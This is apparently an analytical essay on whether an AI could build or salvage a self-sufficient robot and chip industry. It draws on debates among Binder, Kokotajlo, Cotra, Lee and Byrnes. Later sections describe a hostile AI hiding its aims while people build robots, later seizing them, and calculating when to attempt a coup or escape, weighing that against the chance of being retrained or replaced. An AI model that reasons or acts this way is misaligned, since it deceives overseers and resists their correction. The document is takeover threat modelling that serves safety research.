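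Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for the new industries would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel. This weakens the pessimist argument that an AI could start with the world's whole industrial base. The AI could use that base, but most of it is unsuited to rapid growth.

Binder also argues that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production." This is correct if output doubles every year and the two sides start out equal. During the slow first phase, when output takes four years to double, a two-year lead gives only about 1.4 times the production. An AI that started with 1% of its rivals' output would need almost seven doublings to catch up even if their output stayed constant, and would never catch up if their output grew as fast as its own.

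A smaller advantage might still be enough. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's output could provide the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. That would be a huge military advantage, but a nuclear-armed rival could threaten the new factories long before they produced enough to create it.

### How much waste can growth survive?

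A simple model shows where inefficiency matters:

growth rate = (robots built per robot per year × yield) − share worn out per year

Here "robots" means the whole stock of robots and the machines they need. Suppose the stock is large enough to start building 1.0 new robots per robot each year, and 20% wear out each year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

| Yield | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 1 million robots after five years |
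|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | About 1 year | 33 million |
| 50% | 0.3 | 2.3 years | 4.5 million |
| 20% | 0 | Never | 1 million |
| 10% | −0.1 | Never | 0.6 million |

At a 20% yield, the robots build just enough usable robots to replace the ones that wear out. A factory with outside suppliers can make up for a low yield by starting more units, as the Manhattan Project and Huawei did. A robot workforce can only start more units by using more of its own machines, which are then unavailable for other work. Brute-force production therefore works much better for making a fixed quantity of goods than for growth.

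In the simple model, the low yield applies to everything. Binder's tenfold rise in cost affects only robots and computing, while steelworks, power stations and construction crews remain as efficient as before. This explains why Binder finds that growth continues, even though scrapping nine out of ten robots would also raise their cost about tenfold. An AI could therefore be very bad at making robots and still grow, if it was good at making the rest of its industry or could buy it from people.

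Poor durability is less of a problem if it means robots take less work to build. Suppose builders could halve the work in each robot by making it last two years instead of five. Each robot could then start 2.0 new ones a year, and 50% of the stock would wear out annually. At a 90% yield, the growth rate would rise from 0.7 to 1.3. Binder makes the same argument about equipment in general. In an economy that doubled every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life as a negligible part of the stock, so cheaper, less durable machines would be a better choice. There is a limit, though, because Lee's robot with the weak elbow would have to build more than 52 replacements a year if nobody could repair it.

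Attacks have the same effect as wear. If an enemy destroyed another 30% of the robots each year, growth would stop at a 50% yield, while at 90% the number of robots would still double in about 1.7 years. So waste that an AI could tolerate in peacetime might stop its growth in a war.

A low yield also makes existing robots more valuable. Starting with ten times as many robots saves 3.3 years at a 90% yield and 7.7 years at 50%, so an AI that is worse at making robots would gain more by taking them from somebody else.

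### Car factories and paid workers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described how such an AI might build a robot economy. A company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, and convert them to make robots, which use similar parts and materials to cars. The factories would make humanoids, mining and construction robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools, all of which would then be used to build more factories.

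In Kokotajlo's account, people would do most of the work at first. The company would pay millions of them to work in special economic zones. An AI would watch through their phones and tell them where to put each part, so even people who knew nothing about construction could help build a factory. Kokotajlo expects growth to be fastest later, when robots do most of the work. As an upper limit on that growth, Kokotajlo points to grass, which can double every few weeks, and algae, which can double in hours.

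Human help would make early inefficiency much less of an obstacle to growth. Suppose factories staffed by people deliver a million usable robots a year. Even if the robots' own yield is only 20%, their number will reach 5 million after five years, because people keep adding more. With a 90% yield, it would reach about 46 million. Low yields would delay explosive growth without preventing it, as long as people kept building robots and improving the design.

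Converting car plants is also realistic. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that an American car plant can be completely refitted in six to ten months, whereas a new factory in the West usually takes at least two years. China can build a new factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint. But a converted car plant does not generate electricity or smelt metal, so conversion would speed up production of the first robots more than the growth of the industries that supply it.

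### AI production supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the later stages using three milestones that can apply to any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least something without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program. Cotra uses "AI production" to mean everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories, the firms that equip them, and power plants.

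An industry can be adequate but extremely inefficient, and adequacy does not guarantee growth. In the simple model, an industry is adequate if its robots can build any usable robots at all, but its stock of robots grows only if they build new ones faster than old ones wear out. A self-sufficient AI would need to pass this higher threshold.

Supremacy is far beyond both. Cotra argues that AIs with supremacy in AI production would also do almost any physical task with a measurable result, including fighting, better without people. By then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and taking over would be trivial. Such an AI would certainly have efficient mass production. But Cotra also thinks a takeover could come earlier, so it wouldn't require supremacy.

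### Humanoid robots in 2026

Today's robots are far from any of these milestones, but their numbers are growing quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter.

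Other counts differ a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three for the first half of the year. Counterpoint found more than 22,000 robots worldwide and Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the robots in Smart Analytics Global's count, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the whole year, reported by Fortune (2026), looks too high on any of these counts.

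Few of these robots are used to make anything. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments and logistics at 5%, while more than 60% went to entertainment and research. Counterpoint's figures imply that manufacturers received fewer than 3,000 humanoids in six months. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. IDC (2026) found a similar pattern in 2025, when performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoids in use. Rapid growth in sales for these uses is weak evidence about how fast a robot workforce could build more robots.

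The factory trials are more informative. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the Chinese company Aitu had a 97% success rate at separating pieces of fabric, for one type of product and one fabric. A robot from another company, PIABOT, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and took as little as 12.9 seconds to tap a hole in a seat-belt part, compared with about 18 for a worker. These are the companies' own figures for narrow, repetitive jobs. Aitu's general manager said that its robots still could not run a whole production process without people. In carmakers' trials, humans are generally still faster than the robots, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

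Small error rates add up here, as they do in SMIC's chipmaking. If any failure ruined the product, a process with 50 steps and a 97% success rate at each step would have a yield of about 22%, barely above the level at which growth stops in the simple model. With a 99.9% success rate at each step, the yield would be 95%. Real factories do better than this because workers notice mistakes and try again, but a factory with no people would need robots that could do the same.

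Robots are even less reliable in unfamiliar places, which matters for repairs and construction. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots from the American company Figure completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes new to them. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%, so the software is improving fast.

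Tesla's new production lines will test Kokotajlo's idea. In October 2026, Tesla announced it had begun making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in space where it used to assemble cars. Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, but warned that the increase would be slow, with setbacks. Tesla's quarterly update gave no target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

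### Cheap robots and slow factories

Binder's central estimate assumes a $30,000 robot that can replace a human manual worker. The price is plausible, since Fortune puts the parts for a Chinese humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, though Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 to build. But the robots available at these prices cannot yet do the work. Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the obstacle, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. This is a good reply if AGI arrives, because better software would then improve every robot at once, although it would not make their motors last longer.

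Some jobs might also be hard to automate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that this would restrain growth, because the tasks machines do badly limit the gains from the tasks they do well. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all of production, including making more machines. The two views are compatible, since they differ mainly on whether automation is complete.

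Binder answers the weak-link objection by calculating that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks most people can learn, but much less well for grinding the optics of an EUV machine. In a comment on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chipmaking could well be the bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chip factories are a small share of the equipment needed, but conceded that the problem might not be visible in the tables if it sits inside a larger industry.

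New plants also take time to work well. RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid factory, was making only 150 to 500 robots a year when Denain and Rivière studied it, against a target of 10,000. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, said in the Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up supply and maintenance were "entirely separate challenges". General Motors had similar trouble in the 1980s when it tried to run a Michigan factory without people. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the factory.

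Delays do more harm the faster an economy could otherwise grow. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simplified formula:

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

An economy that could grow at 0.7 a year without delays would grow at only about 0.45, and double in a year and a half, if new machines took a year to start work. An AI could shorten the delay by building around the clock and skipping permits, but concrete would still need time to set and new chip factories would still need time to raise their yields.

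Parts would also run short. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes for robots' joints, which would cap humanoid output at about 500,000 a year even if robot makers bought all of them. But they think the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027, partly because wartime governments have achieved comparable increases. Their estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots, so it could be too low.

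### Would anyone try to stop it?

Rival governments would notice a build-up on this scale long before the robots were numerous. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them. Kokotajlo expects governments eventually to treat another country's rapid AI progress as a threat to their existence, as they would a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. They might sabotage the factories or build their own, and the leader would lose its advantage either way.

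Pessimists reply that people would see the build-up and welcome it. Davidson and Hadshar point out that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comforts of the very rich. Binder expects investors to rush in because the profits would be so large. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. In a podcast for Forethought, Binder argues that this competition would destabilise any agreement to keep growth slow. Fear of rivals, which sceptics expect to stop an AI's build-up, could instead lead every government to pay for one.

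An AI with hostile aims would then have no reason to reveal them early. It could run the factories obediently while people bought the machines, repaired them and corrected their faults. It would not need to produce anything efficiently by itself, because its customers would insist on efficiency. The danger would come once there were enough robots and factories to be worth seizing.

This reply explains the AI's motive better than it explains how the AI would gain control. Buyers in many countries would own the robots, and rival companies might supply the AI that ran them. An AI that controlled one company's robots would still face everyone else's, built during the same boom. It would have to win over the other AIs, break into their machines, or fight a world that had just acquired an enormous capacity to make weapons.

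## Running on salvaged machines after human workers are gone

An AI that outlived all people would have no enemies and no deadline. But nobody would repair its power lines or sell it chips. Until it could make its own hardware, it would have to rely on the enormous stock people had left behind, with almost no new supply.

In an online discussion, a critic claimed that without modern industry, an AI's robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that even a tiny start would be enough. He imagined everyone on Earth dying at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single solar-powered chip and remotely controlling two robots. Byrnes asked what exactly would break in this scenario, which he did not offer as a realistic forecast.

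### From two robots to many

The two robots would begin by searching nearby houses for chips and solar panels. Each chip they connected to a panel would run another copy of the AI. When one robot broke, the other would repair it. They would build a third from salvaged parts, then a fourth, and the growing workforce would search faster. The AI would not have to make its own chips until much later.

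Byrnes points out that students have built clumsy remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without fingers. People were operating these robots, so they are evidence that cheap hardware can do useful work under a good operator, but weaker evidence that such hardware could build another robot.

The riskiest time is the beginning, because two robots can repair each other only while one of them works. Suppose each is broken one day in ten, and that breakdowns are independent. Both would be broken one day in a hundred, so the AI would probably be left without a working robot within the first year. With five robots, all five would be broken one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A storm or a missing spare part could still stop them all at once. Byrnes expects that a real AI would have many robots in different places, which would make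 an early accident much less serious.

A participant in a related discussion suspected that robots built from scrap would get worse with each generation, and that building them would wear out the originals. If each robot were 90% as precise as the one that built it, the tenth generation of copies would be 35% as precise as the originals.

But the AI would not have to make copies of copies. If two original robots each built 50 more, all 100 would be first-generation copies. Salvaged motors and bearings would also keep their factory precision. And a tool can make a better tool if its user measures and corrects the errors, which is how human toolmakers progressed from hand tools to accurate lathes. Wear on the originals is the more serious part of the objection, since they would have to last until their copies could build robots too.

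### Electricity without a grid

The critic worried mainly about power, arguing that the grid would probably collapse within days, generators would break down within weeks or months, and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The critic cited only Reddit threads, but the prediction is plausible for most of the grid. Power stations need fuel, repairs and operators who match supply to demand, and even the idle reactors at Zaporizhzhia need a large staff. An AI in an ordinary data centre would stop running when the backup generators ran out of diesel.

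Byrnes replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but Byrnes thinks a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wire. The critic had missed the assumption about solar power and, once it was clear, accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

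This was a large concession. The critic had earlier guessed that after a collapse AIs could not keep producing robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years, because they would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone. The point about resources was the weaker one, since an empty city contains a lot of refined steel and copper. The remaining dispute was over how much power the AI could collect, how long its machines would last and how much computing each robot would need.

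With a battery, one rooftop solar panel could run an H100 for between one and two and a half hours a day. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for that many chips at over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts for each H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. If a 400-watt panel produces a sixth of its rated power on average, allowing for nights and clouds, it supplies about 67 watts. An H100 would need ten such panels to run continuously, or 20 with the usual data-centre overheads.

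That would slow the AI down but not stop it, and solar panels on the roofs of one or two houses would be enough to run it continuously. Panels should last 25 to 30 years, so Byrnes expects chips to be the tighter limit. An old plan for robots to build up industry on the Moon, which Jack Clark summarises in a newsletter, supports this. The planners thought it would take a few decades and six generations of machines. The first generation could already make solar cells, but only the last could make all its own electronics. Byrnes's AI would face a similar gap and would have to use salvaged chips until it could make its own.

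### How long would the chips last?

Data centres hold far fewer GPUs, the type of processor that runs most AI, than the hundreds of millions Byrnes guessed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's own figures of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips sold outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds the other large makers and estimates that the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were probably running. Neither count includes the graphics cards in home computers, which are numerous but less suitable.

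Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that five companies own 71% of that capacity. Robots that reached one of these companies' data centres could salvage a large number of chips at once, though a fire or flood there could also destroy them.

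Published failure rates vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best. That is one failure for every 19 years of a single chip's running time. Many such failures need only a restart. When Meta trained a model on 992 GPUs, it had to restart the work about every 14 hours, but the chips were not dying at anything like that rate.
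- *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters. Many of these failures needed repair by the manufacturer, which would no longer exist.
- Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years but notes that the figure is controversial. Owners have a reason to retire working chips when better ones become available, and an AI with no new chips would keep them.

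If chips fail at a constant rate, the number left is:

chips left = starting chips × (1 − share lost per month)^months

Starting with 16 million chips, and treating each H100-equivalent as one chip, this gives:

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per 19 chip-years | 12.3 million | 9.5 million | 5.6 million |
| Average life of six years | 7.0 million | 3.0 million | 570,000 |
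| 2% lost per month | 4.8 million | 1.4 million | 125,000 |
| 5% lost per month | 740,000 | 34,000 | About 70 |

The table counts every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic. A robot could replace a bad cable or power supply, or assemble one working server from two broken ones, though it could not fix every fault. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI computing system, and found that the most vulnerable part of the GPU hardware was a small control processor. Memory was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the hardware. The study projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures, even with people maintaining the systems.

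Assuming a constant failure rate could be too optimistic, because old chips may fail much faster than new ones. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only in 2022, so nobody knows how many will still work after 20 years.

The AI could also make its supply of chips last longer by leaving most of them switched off. If it ran 10,000 at a time and lost 5% of them a month, it would use up about 6,000 a year. A stock of 16 million would cover those losses for over 2,600 years, so the limit would be how long chips last in storage. They could probably last a few decades if the AI kept them cool and dry. If it ran a million at a time, the same loss rate would use up 600,000 a year, and the spares would be gone in 25 years.

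### How much computing does a robot need?

The number of robots the AI could control depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Byrnes thinks one chip, or even less, could run an AI as capable as a person. He notes that some people believe controlling a robot in real time will always take something like 10,000 high-quality chips. On the first view, 16 million chips could control at least 16 million robots. On the second, they could control only 1,600, and each robot would need 100,000 solar panels for its chips alone. In that case the thought experiment could not begin, because a single chip could not operate the first robot.

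The critic expected the first AIs able to transform the economy to need more computing than Byrnes assumes. Recent trends favour Byrnes. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much. Epoch AI also expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. However, these trends concern current models, none of which could rebuild an industry.

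An AI without human workers could also accept slow robots. A robot that paused for a minute before each movement would be useless in a war, but it could still take apart a car. Planned Obsolescence adds that a population of AIs could grow for a while on the same hardware by compressing itself into smaller models. That would help until it ran out of software improvements.

### Making chips slowly with electron beams

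Eventually the AI would have to make new chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says almost all of today's AI chips come from a single company in Taiwan, which depends on suppliers around the world, including ASML. A few thousand robots could not recreate this network. Byrnes argues they would not have to, because people designed the network to make chips cheaply in huge numbers rather than to be simple.

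Byrnes's alternative is electron-beam lithography. An EUV machine prints a whole section of a pattern at once, like a photograph, while an electron beam draws the pattern bit by bit, like a pen. Byrnes says that electron beams can draw finer patterns than EUV machines can print and that the equipment is vastly easier to build. The drawback is speed. The shortest possible writing time is:

time = electric charge needed per unit area × area written ÷ beam current

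Suppose the coating on the wafer needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, and the pattern covers half of a standard wafer, or about 353 square centimetres. One layer then takes about 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days. A chip might need 40 such layers, so a single machine would take four and a half years to finish a wafer. The AI would do better to work on pieces of silicon the size of one chip. A piece of four square centimetres would take under six hours per layer and a little over nine days for all 40.

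More beams make the process faster. Mapper, a Dutch company that went bankrupt in 2018, designed a machine with about 65,000 beams to write one wafer layer an hour. The following table compares the two, assuming 40 layers per wafer and machines that never stop:

| | One beam | About 65,000 beams |
|---|---|---|
| Time per wafer layer | 41 days | 1 hour |
| Machines for 1,000 wafers a month | 55,000 | 56 |
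| Machines for 20,000 wafers a month | 1.1 million | 1,100 |

A plant making 1,000 wafers a month would be modest. Nikkei reports about 20,000 a month for China's advanced chipmaking. Byrnes imagined warehouses covering square kilometres and holding millions of machines. That picture is about right, since the modest plant would need 55,000 single-beam machines, which would cover 1.1 square kilometres if each took up 20 square metres.

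No company does this because each layer would cost too much. A single-beam machine that cost $1 million would write about 45 layers in five years, at over $22,000 each. A $200 million EUV machine that printed 150 layers an hour would finish 6.6 million in the same time, at about $30 each. A chipmaker that chose the single-beam machine would soon go bankrupt. An AI with no competitors could still choose it if it could not build an EUV machine but could build this simpler one.

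The AI might not need even that large a plant. At the yield of about 30% used earlier for Huawei's 400 mm² dies, a wafer provides about 53 good ones. An AI that wanted to replace 1,000 worn-out chips a year would need only 19 wafers a year, which about 85 single-beam machines could write. This would be extreme brute-force production, but a small population of AIs could sustain itself this way. A large population would have to build tens of thousands of machines and keep them working. If each of 55,000 machines needed one repair a month, the robots would have to make about 1,800 repairs a day.

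Byrnes's argument is weaker for the rest of chipmaking, because an electron beam replaces only the printing. The AI would still have to purify silicon, etch the patterns, add layers of metal and make memory, and each of these steps has its own supply chain. Mapper's design also gained speed by adding a great deal of complexity, which suggests a trade-off between speed and simplicity. Byrnes also mentions growing brain-like computers from living material. Brains show that such computers are physically possible, but nobody knows how to make one that could run an AI like this.

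### Cotra and Lee on doing without people

Byrnes and the critic argued about whether an AI could restart industry after it had stopped. The 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee was mainly about when AIs could keep industry running by themselves. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) had proposed this ability as a clearer milestone than AGI, which people define too loosely for anyone to settle whether it has already arrived.

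An AI running on salvaged machines might count as self-sufficient without a fully automated economy, as long as it could keep copying itself. Cotra says that AIs with too few robots when people disappeared might struggle to maintain the grid, but might also find a creative workaround. If Byrnes is right, AI could therefore become self-sufficient well before chip factories run without human workers.

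Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee bases this partly on reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere, though the company has grown a lot. Lee expects that going from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

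Starship's slow growth is only partly relevant to an AI operating without people. The company had to make a profit while competing with people who deliver lunches cheaply, and the AI would have no such competition. But Lee also attributes the slow growth to the work of making robots reliable and easy to repair, which the AI would still have to do.

#### Hands and repairs

Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The human body also heals, and with food and rest it can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Lee compares this with flight, where engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some ways but still cannot build a bird.

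The student robots that Byrnes describes partly support Cotra, because a human operator did useful work with crude hardware, such as making coffee. But making coffee requires far less precision than repairing a chipmaking machine. Lee also accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. In that case, poor reliability would be a much more serious problem than poor hands.

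Cotra thinks AIs might also skip humanoids by inventing small, self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee considers this possible but thinks it could take decades.

#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

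Cotra answers that companies will train AIs in these skills because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, since chip factories have probably automated most routine work already. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped build and staff new factories would be valuable.

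The first answer helps only an AI that waits until this training has happened. The second would also help Byrnes's AI, but that AI would be experimenting with machines it could not easily replace. If learning took 30 years, it would have to ration its salvaged chips.

#### The number of people still needed

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Lee expects that number to fall slowly, because the cheapest arrangement is often a specialised robot that does 95% to 99% of a job and a person who does the rest. Lee thinks that well before full self-sufficiency, perhaps by a decade or more, an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, but hopes people would refuse.

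Lee's estimate that such a society would still need tens of millions of people assumes something like the modern economy, with thousands of products and scattered mines. The AI in Byrnes's scenario could take copper wire from empty buildings, so it would not need the mine in Chile for a long time. Survival on a small scale might therefore take far fewer workers than Lee estimates, but growth would eventually require most of the jobs on Lee's list.

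Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production and track how many people the whole process needs. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to keep a hostile AI running. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots, and would take a rapid increase in even mediocre ones as a sign of having been too sceptical. Shipments rose rapidly in 2026, but few of the robots went to factories, so the rise does not yet strongly support Cotra's view.

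### Why an AI might wait

If an AI relied on salvage, its survival would depend on its first few robots, on chips whose lifespan nobody knows and on skills it might not have. An AI that wanted to survive and expected to need people would therefore have a good reason to wait while they built more robots and taught AIs to run factories. RAND's requirement that an AI keep going without human help would become easier to meet each year.

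Waiting also has risks for the AI. People might discover its intentions, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and a rival AI might act first. Suppose it has a 20% chance of surviving alone today and would have a 90% chance in five years. If each year of waiting carries a 10% risk of one of these setbacks, it has a 59% chance of getting through the five years and a 53% chance overall of surviving alone, so it should wait. If the risk is 30% a year, the overall chance falls to 15%, and acting at once is better. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 26% a year.

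Better monitoring could therefore lead an AI to act early, while it was still likely to fail. If it attempted a coup or an escape, that would probably be good for people, who could stop it and learn from the attempt. But if its plan began with killing everyone, its later failure would not save anyone. An AI might also act too early if it misjudged its own abilities or thought that one panel and two robots were enough.

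The critic concluded, more hopefully, that if AIs must rely on human industry until it is fully automated, people have more time to find and control dangerous ones. Cotra suggests using that time to look for warning signs that an AI is trying to make itself less dependent on people, as one planning a takeover probably would. Such signs would be hard to interpret, because companies that want to automate their factories are openly trying to reduce the need for people too.
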